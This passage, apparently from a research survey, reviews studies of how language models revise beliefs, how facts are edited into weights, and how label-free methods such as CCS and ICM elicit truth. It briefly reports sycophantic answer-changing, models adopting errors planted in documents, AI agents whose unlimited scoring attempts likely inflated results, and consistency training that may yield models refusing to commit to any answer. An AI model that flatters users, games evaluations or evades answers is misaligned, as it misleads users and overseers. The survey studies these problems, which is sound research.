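| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On the priority task, the models gave up a correct answer more than half the time. They scored 93.1% on the other cases, but this doesn't show that they handle change well, because a model that took the withdrawal to mean "B is out of the running" would get all of those cases right and all the "stay" cases wrong. Some of the written explanations contain this mistake.

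The results vary a lot between models, and size doesn't explain the differences. When the answer should have stayed the same, Llama-3.1-8B was right 91% of the time on the priority task, Qwen3-4B 29% and the larger Qwen3-14B only 17%.

Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the "stay" cases by only 3 points on average, and a general request to be accurate raised it by 1 point. Park and colleagues then trained five of the models on 500 to 1,000 examples from each test. This raised accuracy on the "stay" cases by 32 to 53 points on the test used in training, depending on the test. But training on the priority task raised it by only 2 to 6 points on the other three, and Llama's accuracy fell 11 points on FOLIO. The models may have learned the pattern of each test more than a general habit of checking the remaining evidence.

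Many models tested on Belief-R revised their conclusions too rarely, while the models here gave theirs up too readily. The wording may explain the difference, because a model tested on Belief-R has to notice that the new premise matters, whereas the word "withdraw" is an obvious cue that something should change.

### Evidence or pressure?

Users also push back on a chatbot's answers without withdrawing or adding any information. A user who replies "I don't think that's right" may have a good reason or may be mistaken. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in just to please the user. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for how well models track a user's opinions over several sessions, distinguishes revision, a change caused by outside evidence, from drift, a change caused by the model's own bias without any new information. The same distinction applies to changes in a model's own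 answers.

Under Bayes' rule, a user's objection is evidence that an answer is wrong to the extent that the user is more likely to object when it is wrong than when it is right. A pharmacist's objection to a dose therefore deserves more weight than an anonymous user's, even if the pharmacist cites no source. Repeating an objection adds little evidence, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not they are right.

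AGM is poorly suited to handling user statements, because its Success postulate would make the model accept all of them. Later theories drop that postulate. One version rejects any new statement that conflicts with a core of protected beliefs. This prevents a user from changing the model's beliefs about basic arithmetic, but a misconception in the core would be equally hard to correct.

A fair test of a model has to include cases where it should change its answer and cases where it shouldn't, because a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test of sycophancy alone. When a model does change its answer because of evidence, the new answer can still be false. In *ClashEval*, models replaced correct answers with errors planted in documents.

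### A hidden choice that doesn't stay the same

All these tests assume that the model has a settled view to revise. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* with a version of Twenty Questions. One model was given a list of ten numbers or ten things and told to secretly pick one. A second model asked yes-or-no questions to find out which. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model in the copy what it had picked, so that the question couldn't influence later answers in the real game.

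The table shows the percentage of turns in which the model named a different target from the one before.

| Model | Numbers | Things |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 11 |
| with reasoning | 29 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 38 |
| with reasoning | 54 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12 |
| with reasoning | 71 | 33 |

The target changed at least once in almost every game. Randomness explains little of this, since the researchers turned it off wherever the model's provider allowed. GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers never contradicted each other, according to the model that judged them, so a user would not have noticed that its target kept changing.

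The model may never have picked a target, in which case "changed its mind" is the wrong description. The conversation contains the list, the questions and the answers, but no record of a choice, so when someone asks for the target, the model can name anything that fits the answers so far. The targets were stable when the researchers put the choice in the conversation, so recording the choice in a private note would solve the problem in practice.

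Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for the ten targets close to their starting values. The target then changed on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but it still changed at least once in 95% of games. This result applies to arbitrary choices. A model's answer about the capital of France should be much more stable because a lot of training text supports it.

### Editing a fact in the weights

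A correction in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. To make it last, developers have to change the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Retraining a large model for every new fact would be far too expensive, so researchers have developed ways to edit single facts.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) describe the usual approach in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. A fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Beyoncé, latest album and *Cowboy Carter*. The editor takes a prompt like "Beyoncé's latest album is" and adjusts the model's weights, often in no more than 20 to 40 small steps, until the model completes the prompt with the new title. Researchers then check whether answers that depend on the fact have also changed and whether unrelated answers have stayed the same.

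Editing one fact in a model often leaves the answers that depend on it unchanged. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in London might still recommend the tower to visitors to Seattle. The edit rewards the model for one completion of one sentence, without covering what follows from that sentence. Ordinary training doesn't teach this skill either, because the model learns from fixed text and fixed ratings and never has to take in a new fact and work out what else must change.

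To measure the problem exactly, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world with built-in dependencies between facts. This let them calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each edit. For instance, people in this world who studied at a school of architecture are likely to be architects, so a reasoner told that someone studied at one should become more confident that the person is an architect. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones, and its beliefs were no longer coherent.

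Developers can also spell out a new fact's consequences in the training data. A language model can write many documents in which the fact is true, such as news reports, encyclopedia entries and travel guides, and the developer trains on all of them. Deductive closure training similarly has the model generate statements that follow from a fact. Both methods give the model more than one sentence to learn from, but they take more computation than a single edit, and someone still has to decide what the consequences are.

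### What would a correct edit be?

Deciding how a model's beliefs should change when the evidence changes is hard. Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with model editing, and several would remain even if editing methods worked perfectly.

Many edits don't have a single correct outcome. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else. This is the Massaguassú problem without an agreed ranking of beliefs. The problem is worse for more extreme edits. Developers might test an editing method by making a model believe that the moon is made of cheese, but nobody can say what the model should then believe the Apollo astronauts brought back.

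Even ordinary consequences can be uncertain. If biologists find that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The right amount also depends on what the model believed before, and Hase and colleagues know of no earlier work on editing that accounts for this.

A request to edit a model's beliefs usually lacks context. "The Space Needle is in London" comes without the source, date or reason that a person would use to interpret it. Such a statement could mean that the old belief was wrong or that the world has changed. If Beyoncé releases another album, the old answer was right until then, and a good edit would preserve it as a fact about the past. It is also unclear when a model should refuse an edit. Developers want their own corrections to work every time, but they don't want a stranger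 to be able to remove a safety restriction in the same way.

Almost all standard tests of model editing replace a true answer with a false one, which is convenient because researchers can be sure the model didn't already believe the false answer. But Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting a falsehood was easier than correcting an error, so success on these tests probably overstates how well editing removes hallucinations.

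An edit can change a model's stated confidence without changing its token probabilities, or the reverse. A model can express 80% confidence in the answer "Cowboy Carter" by giving it a probability of 80%, or by writing "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" with a probability of 100%. An edit that raises the answer's probability from 80% to 95% may not change what the model writes about its confidence.

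### Should a language model be coherent at all?

So far we have assumed that a model's beliefs ought to fit together. In a companion paper, *Are Language Models Rational?*, some of the same researchers (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) consider two objections to this assumption and answer both.

Language models learn from internet text, which is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is doing what it was trained to do. Its internal states are good or bad only according to how well they help it predict text. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so a contradiction in their beliefs means that they have misrepresented it.

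Hofweber and colleagues accept this for pretrained models but argue that later training can give a model a new standard. If people reward true answers, the model's internal states are there partly to produce truth, and two contradictory statements can't both be true. Connecting the model to cameras or training it on text chosen for accuracy might have the same effect. The paper acknowledges the obvious weakness that human raters reward what they believe to be true, so the connection to the truth is indirect.

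The other objection is that a model has no clear degrees of belief. It gives probabilities to the next token, and the probability that a word comes next is different from the probability that a statement is true. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and computing

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The model's degree of belief in p, cr(p), is as(p)/(as(p) + ds(p)), where as(p) is the total probability of all answers that agree, such as "yes" or "indeed", and ds(p) is the total for all answers that disagree. If agreement has a probability of 60%, disagreement 15% and evasive answers the other 25%, the degree of belief is 0.60/0.75, or 80%. The definition relies only on the model's answers, so it would fail for a model that lies.

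A theorem by the philosopher James Joyce gives a reason to make degrees of belief coherent. Suppose a model gives p a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, which add up to more than 1. Lowering both by 0.15 makes them coherent. The table compares each pair's total squared distance from the truth, which is the Brier score without averaging, so lower is better.

| Degrees of belief in p and not-p | If p is true | If p is false |
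|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The coherent pair in the second row is more accurate than the incoherent pair whether or not p is true. Joyce proved that such a coherent alternative always exists. This is a reason to think consistency helps accuracy, but the gain here is small, and it holds only for the right kind of repair. The pair in the third row is also coherent, but if p is true, it is much less accurate than the incoherent pair.

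Hofweber and colleagues are more doubtful about norms for changing beliefs over time. Bayesian updating needs evidence, and they see no clear sense in which current models have any, since most don't perceive the world. They also regard an edit as something done to a model rather than the model's rational response, although the resulting beliefs should still be coherent. Their view of evidence seems too strict for models that read search results and tool outputs before answering. Park and colleagues could state exactly what evidence their models had and which answers it supported.

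Developers can want coherence without settling this dispute, because when a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong. The dispute matters more for finding the cause. If an edited model contradicts itself, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be accurately reproducing contradictions in its training text. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need models trained on text whose contradictions they control, like the one Hase and colleagues built.

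### What belief revision assumes, costs and achieves

Revision assumes that the new information is better than what it replaces, and that someone can identify which other answers the change affects. Revising within a conversation also requires the relevant facts and choices to be in the text the model reads. Editing the weights assumes that the model has a stable belief to change.

Instructions in a conversation require no training, and a short written explanation adds only a little text to each answer. Park and colleagues' training needed at most 1,000 examples per test, but its benefits mostly did not carry over to other tests. A single edit takes a few dozen training steps and adds no computation to later answers, though checking for side effects can take much more work than the edit itself.

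When models had to keep an answer after losing one reason for it, having them write out their reasoning raised accuracy by 13 to 28 points, and training them on the same kind of task raised it by 32 to 53 points. Edits changed the targeted answer but often failed to change related ones, which can introduce new contradictions. None of these experiments measured a hallucination rate.

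## Finding true answers by searching for a coherent set

Belief revision needs new information, but for some questions nobody can supply it because people don't know the answers or can't judge them reliably. Label-free methods search for a set of answers that fit together, without using human labels, reference answers or outside documents. The hope is that the model already distinguishes true from false internally and that coherence will reveal this distinction.

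### Contrast-Consistent Search

A clear yes-or-no question has exactly one right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this fact to look for truth inside a model. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair.
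2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word.
4. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to turn the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true.

SAPLMA, the activation classifier that did well in the OpenHalDet comparison, learns from answers that people have labelled right or wrong. CCS has no labels, so it trains the probe to minimise the average of

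(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ its probability for the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term requires the smaller probability to be close to zero.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
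| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The top two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it does not determine which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the more accurate one, so their evaluation used the reference answers to make one choice per test set.

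On ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. Asking the models directly gave the right answer 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on correct answers was right 83.7% of the time, so the activations evidently contained a good deal of information that CCS missed. The accuracy of CCS varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as the accuracy of direct questioning did.

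Misleading prompts produced the result that attracted most interest. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed accurate, at 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the long prefix may simply have confused them. The drop in accuracy therefore does not establish that the model knew the answers and was imitating the errors in the prompt.

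### Other features fit equally well

Burns and colleagues expected few features besides truth to meet these two requirements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet them. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the work on semantic entropy.)

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss, zero, by checking only whether a question contains the letter z. It gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for every question with a z, and the reverse for every other question. The loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. This probe wrongly answers "Yes" to "Do zebras lay eggs?" and "No" to "Are cats mammals?".

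A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that for any CCS probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss.

The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe. A simple probe can't represent every feature, and which one it learns depends partly on which features the model represents most strongly, called salient features. If truth is the most salient difference between the texts, CCS may well find it, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

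Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when something else is more salient. They added "Banana" to the end of half of a set of film reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest, then ran the reviews through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not.

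Real datasets are unlikely to contain such words, but they do contain opinions. In the next experiment, each review came with the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, and the probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. The paper mentions a simpler explanation, that the probes only detected whether Alice's word matched the answer being tested. A third experiment partly rules this out. Its prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never gave her opinion of the text being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, and they did well on every other topic.

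In a fourth experiment, which added no distraction, instructing Chinchilla to interpret TruthfulQA questions literally made the probes more accurate. A developer without labels could not know which wording to use.

Most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from the way the contrast pairs are written, and its consistency rule may not be what makes it work. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, imposes no rule about probabilities. Yet it reached 70.1% accuracy in Burns and colleagues' own tests, only about a point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

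*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) later reformulated CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution. This version performs about as well as the original and doesn't depend on random starting values, which removes the variation between probes. However, it can still find the wrong feature.

### Adding more related statements

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) extends the CCS loss from a statement and its negation to any number of related statements. It measures incoherence as the distance from the probe's probabilities to the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability.

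Suppose a probe gives "tomorrow will be rainy" a probability of 0.6, "warm and rainy" 0.3 and "cold and rainy" 0.5. If every day is either warm or cold, the last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 0.8. The closest coherent probabilities, measured by squared differences, are about 0.67, 0.23 and 0.43. The penalty grows with the distance between the probe's probabilities and these. With only a statement and its negation, the first term of the CCS loss is exactly twice the total squared difference.

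The same penalty can cover several wordings of each statement and several probes on different layers of the model. Hess and Levine suggest that if the incoherence stays high despite training, the model may have no beliefs about those statements, or the probes may have failed to find them. It is less clear what should replace the second term, which keeps the probe from being indecisive.

More rules would eliminate features like "Banana", which has nothing to do with the weather, but would do much less to eliminate features that represent Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a language model would benefit from representing what other people believe, because this helps it predict what they write. The beliefs of a person or political group are also largely coherent, so a search for coherent beliefs may find those instead.

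### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses a model's predictions, whereas CCS uses its activations. ICM labels a large set of claims as true or false, then either trains the model on those labels or puts the labelled claims in the prompt as examples. Each claim is a short text, such as a maths problem with a proposed solution, that ends in "I think this Claim is", to be completed with "True" or "False".

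ICM looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To compute mutual predictability, the software takes one item at a time, puts all the others in the prompt with their labels, and records the probability the pretrained model gives to the item's own label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is high if each label is easy to predict from the rest, as when all the labels follow one rule that the model recognises.

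The number of contradictions is the number of pairs of labels that can't both be right. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and neither can two different answers to the same question or maths problem. The paper's definition counts the consistent pairs instead, which would penalise consistency. The rest of the method makes sense only when counting the contradictory pairs.

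Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table adds invented probabilities and sets α to 1. T stands for true and F for false.

| Labels for 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
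|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, T, F, T | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| T, F, T, F | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| F, T, T, F | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| T, T, T, T | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

Labelling every item "True" gives the best predictability, because a model that has just read three items marked "True" will predict the same label for the fourth. This useless set of labels would score highest without the logical term, which subtracts contradictions from the score and so ranks the correct labels first.

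The row with every label reversed is as free of contradictions as the correct one. It scores lower only because the model has learned something about what "harmless" means. ICM therefore has a way to tell true from false that CCS lacks, but it depends on what the model has learned about the meaning of the words in the prompt.

### The search, step by step

With two possible labels each, 1,000 items have more than 10^300 possible sets of labels, so ICM builds up a good set gradually.

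1. Pick eight items and label them at random. With none, the model has too little context to understand the task. Random labels for the whole dataset often trap the search in a bad solution.
2. Pick another item. It can be one that already has a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled items that share a rule with a labelled one are about 100 times as likely to come up.
3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the current labels.
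4. Repair any contradiction. For each conflicting pair, try every consistent combination of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it is higher, keep the change. If it is lower by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise undo it. Then return to step 2.

The last step uses the same rule as samplers for energy-based models, treating the score as negative energy. The temperature T falls as the search goes on, which is called simulated annealing. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first iteration, when T is 10, but about 6% at the hundredth and 1% at the five-thousandth. Early on, the search can therefore move away from a poor set of labels that no single change would improve.

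Step 4, the repair step, matters more than the formula suggests. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, so a contradiction lowers the score no more than a 2% drop in the probability of one label does. At that setting, the four "true" labels in the table would score −12 and the correct ones −21, so without repairs the search would choose the wrong set. They report that maximising the score without repairs left many contradictions.

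The logical rules help more on some tasks than on others. Without them, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers, the search nearly always ended by giving every example the same label. The random initial labels matter less. With an 8-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped only moderately when all eight were wrong.

### How accurate are the labels?

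For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model judged whether a proposed solution was correct. For TruthfulQA, it judged whether an answer was true, and for Alpaca, which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. The table shows percentage accuracy on test items after fine-tuning on about 2,000 to 2,600 labelled examples. The CCS column reports results for the best layer and the better of the two readings.

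| Test | Model | Asked directly | CCS | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels for maths and TruthfulQA. It did better than training on human labels for Alpaca, but each of those labels came from one person, while the test used the majority judgment of four. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ICM fell somewhat short of correct labels on TruthfulQA.

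Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they deleted the true labels from their data files and ran the search again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on a different model.

One test of whether ICM can exceed human ability was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. Five annotators got 60% of a sample of 100 pairs right. The model reached 80% with ICM labels, the same as with correct labels. People can't label these pairs well, so a method that doesn't need human labels has a clear advantage on this task.

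They also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Searching for coherent answers can bring out a distinction the model already makes, but it can't identify which distinction the user has in mind.

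In comments on the LessWrong announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a reader who reimplemented the method reported something similar. When asked to explain its labels for TruthfulQA, the model described one group as factually correct and the other as myths. On a set of everyday moral dilemmas, it separated restraint from assertiveness, neither of which is the "true" side. This evidence is anecdotal, and a model's explanation of its own labels may be wrong.

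### Training a chatbot without human labels

Wen and colleagues then tried ICM on a commercial model. They used it to label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model for reinforcement learning on the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. Since the examples were too long to fit in one prompt, they split the data into parts, trained the model on all parts but one, and had it relabel the part left out.

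The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and coding. Another reward model, from the training of Claude 4 Opus, scored the responses, so the results reflect that model's ratings, not how often the assistant is right. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the experiment using Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the assistant trained without human labels did better.

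Human labels regained the advantage with the stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. On RewardBench, a test for reward models, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels beat the one trained on ICM labels. Its lead was largest on the two hardest parts, where it scored 66% and most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

### A simpler method that does about as well

ICM has several parts, and the search is the most expensive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a January 2026 study, tested which parts matter. They replaced the search with bootstrapping:

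1. Have the model label some items without any examples.
2. Put eight of these items in a prompt, half labelled true and half false, and have the model label a new batch.
3. Use that batch as examples for the next one, with up to 128 in the prompt.

After each round, they removed contradictions among competing answers to a question. They gave the label "true" to the answer the model rated most likely to be true and to any that agreed with it, and "false" to the others.

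They measured each method by how much it closed the gap between a model's score without examples and its score with correct labels. If those scores are 50% and 70%, a method that reaches 68% has closed 90% of the gap.

| Method | Gap closed with labels as examples | Gap closed with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

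(In the right-hand column, the model repeatedly labels a batch with the method and trains on it.)

Surprisingly, on Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labeled example scored within a point of using correct labels. A random label can't have taught the model anything about helpfulness, so the example must have helped by showing what kind of answer to give. Much of the gap between "asked directly" and "trained on ICM labels" in the earlier table probably has the same cause. The prompts in the original experiments also ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. This may have made the untrained models look worse than they are.

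Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to 46% before the search had finished 256 items. Without correct labels, they could not have identified the peak and stopped there. Other researchers told them about similar problems.

They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA experiment. The software used the reference answers to check whether labels were consistent. It required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were true or both were false, and opposite labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked wrong. The rule therefore requires the model to give all four the same label. Since they can't all be the biggest, the model can easily choose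 "false" even if it knows nothing about Saint Petersburg. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA, the result most directly about false beliefs, is therefore not fully label-free. The leak doesn't affect GSM8K or Alpaca, where the rules use only the answers themselves.

Training on correct labels for about 30,000 items instead of 2,000 raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points. Bootstrapping and similar methods mostly gained nothing from the extra items, and accuracy fell to 50–55% in some runs. A large set of correct labels can teach a model new things, while label-free methods only bring out what it has already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why they can do this.

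### Coherent labels and correct labels

Labels with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in usefulness, so coherence matters even though random labels work well. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict how people in different countries, or supporters of different American parties, answer opinion surveys. For comparison, they changed ICM's labels at random while keeping the share of correct ones the same. With Llama 3.1 70B, the ICM labels led to 71.7% accuracy on the country survey and 81.9% on the party survey, about the same as with real survey answers (71.2% and 81.0%). The randomly changed labels did about 8 points worse on both. Wen and colleagues had seen the same effect in their own tests.

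Errors in ICM's labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, so the examples still fit one clear rule, whereas random errors obscure the rule. Coherent labels are therefore better examples, but the rule they convey can be wrong.

The survey results also support Farquhar and colleagues' warning about Alice. The same search that picks out correct maths solutions picks out a Democrat's opinions when the prompt describes a Democrat, even though opinions aren't true or false. It seems to find whatever coherent point of view the prompt makes most prominent.

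A few outside labels can help to choose among coherent sets of answers. Mahbub and colleagues found that human answers to the questions the model was least certain about helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes AI agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a much weaker one. One of the agents' best methods combined those labels with CCS. The weak labels were often wrong, but they were accurate enough to identify which of the two groups was "true". On a set of chat preferences, the method closed 93% of the gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had tuned four existing methods by hand, and the best of these closed 23%. The agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, which probably inflated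 their result.

### What coherence search assumes, costs and achieves

These methods assume that truth is the most salient difference between the items. Shrivastava and colleagues note that their tests also had roughly equal numbers of true and false items and a definite answer for each. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that no method they tried was reliable when these conditions failed. The model must also be capable enough. With OLMo-3-7B, ICM examples gave worse results than no examples on three of Mahbub and colleagues' four datasets.

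CCS takes little computation, since the model runs only twice on each question and only a small probe needs training. ICM takes two to four attempts per item, and each attempt runs the model once for every item labelled so far. Labelling 256 items therefore takes at least 33,000 runs, and doubling the items quadruples the runs. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model on four H200 processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. A model fine-tuned on the labels needs no extra computation to answer.

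CCS was 4 points more accurate than asking the model directly. ICM labels raised accuracy by 18 to 31 points, though random examples and better prompts account for part of that. Mahbub and colleagues asked models separately about the two opposing answers to each survey question. Models given ICM examples contradicted themselves less often than models given real survey answers as examples. In all these experiments, models judged or chose between answers that someone else had written, so none measured how often models hallucinate in answers they write themselves.

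## Training a model to agree with itself across related questions

ICM first searches for a coherent set of labels and then trains the model on it. Developers can also reward the model during training for giving answers that fit together. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this should become a standard part of training, and they describe many separately developed methods in one framework.

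### Scoring related answers together

Ordinary training grades each answer separately. Suppose a model praises an essay when the user claims to like it, but criticises the same essay when the user claims to dislike it. Either review might get a good grade, and the inconsistency shows only when someone compares the two. Pres and colleagues therefore define a consistency function, φ, which takes several questions with their answers and returns 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. The function checks that if the questions are related in a certain way, the answers are related in a matching way.

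There are two main kinds of rule:

- Invariance: the answer should stay the same when the question changes in a way that doesn't matter, such as new wording or a hint about the user's opinion. In symbols, f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model and g changes the question x.
- Equivariance: the answer should change in step with the question. In symbols, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). If g negates a question, g′ turns "yes" into "no". The same form covers new facts, since a model that learns that a company has moved to Oslo should also change its answer about the country.

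The simplest way to use φ is to add it to the usual training objective as a penalty. Training then maximises

L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

where L(θ) is the usual objective for a model with weights θ, E[φ] is the average of φ over the model's answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is a whale a fish?" 60% of the time and "yes" to "Is it false that a whale is a fish?" 80% of the time. The answers contradict each other when both are "yes" or both are "no". If we sample them independently, this happens 48% and 8% of the time, respectively, so E[φ] is −0.56. Lowering the first probability by 10 points raises E[φ] by 0.06, while lowering the second by the same amount raises it by only 0.02. Like the semantic loss, the penalty acts mostly on the answer the model is less sure of, whether or not that answer is wrong.

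The alternative is a hard constraint, like the one Ahmed and colleagues built into a network's output. Gradient training usually can't enforce such a rule in a language model, so systems apply it when the model answers. Rejection sampling draws sets of answers until it finds one without contradictions. In the whale example, 44% of answer pairs are consistent, so this takes 2.3 attempts on average. Of the consistent pairs, 73% are correct, although the model alone got the first question right only 40% of the time.

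### Consistent but useless answers

A model can satisfy a consistency rule without answering well. The table compares four ways of answering yes-or-no questions on the two kinds of rule.

| The model's answers | Consistent under rewording | Consistent under negation |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Yes | Yes |
| Always "yes" | Yes | No |
| Always "I can't say" | Yes | Yes |
| All reversed | Yes | Yes |

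The negation rule excludes the model that always answers "yes", but no rule of this kind excludes the last two. Pres and colleagues warn that training may produce overly cautious models that avoid contradiction by committing to nothing. They recommend combining the consistency objective with a reward for helpful and specific answers, or training for consistency last, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

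### Training towards the majority across wordings

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) puts each question to a model in 4 to 15 prompt formats. If the model gives the same answer in more than half of them, training makes that answer more likely in all of them. It also pulls the formats where the model answered differently or less confidently towards the average of those where it gave the majority answer most confidently. Training leaves out questions with no majority answer.

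They tested this on 11 classification datasets with two models of 3 billion parameters each. Like Ganesh and colleagues, they measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen formats lead to the same answer. If seven of ten formats give one answer and three give another, agreement is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/90, or 53%. They measured accuracy with F1.

| Dataset and model | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
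|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene), Qwen2.5 | 50.9 | 77.0 | 35.4 | 70.3 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to), Qwen2.5 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 42.4 | 41.7 |
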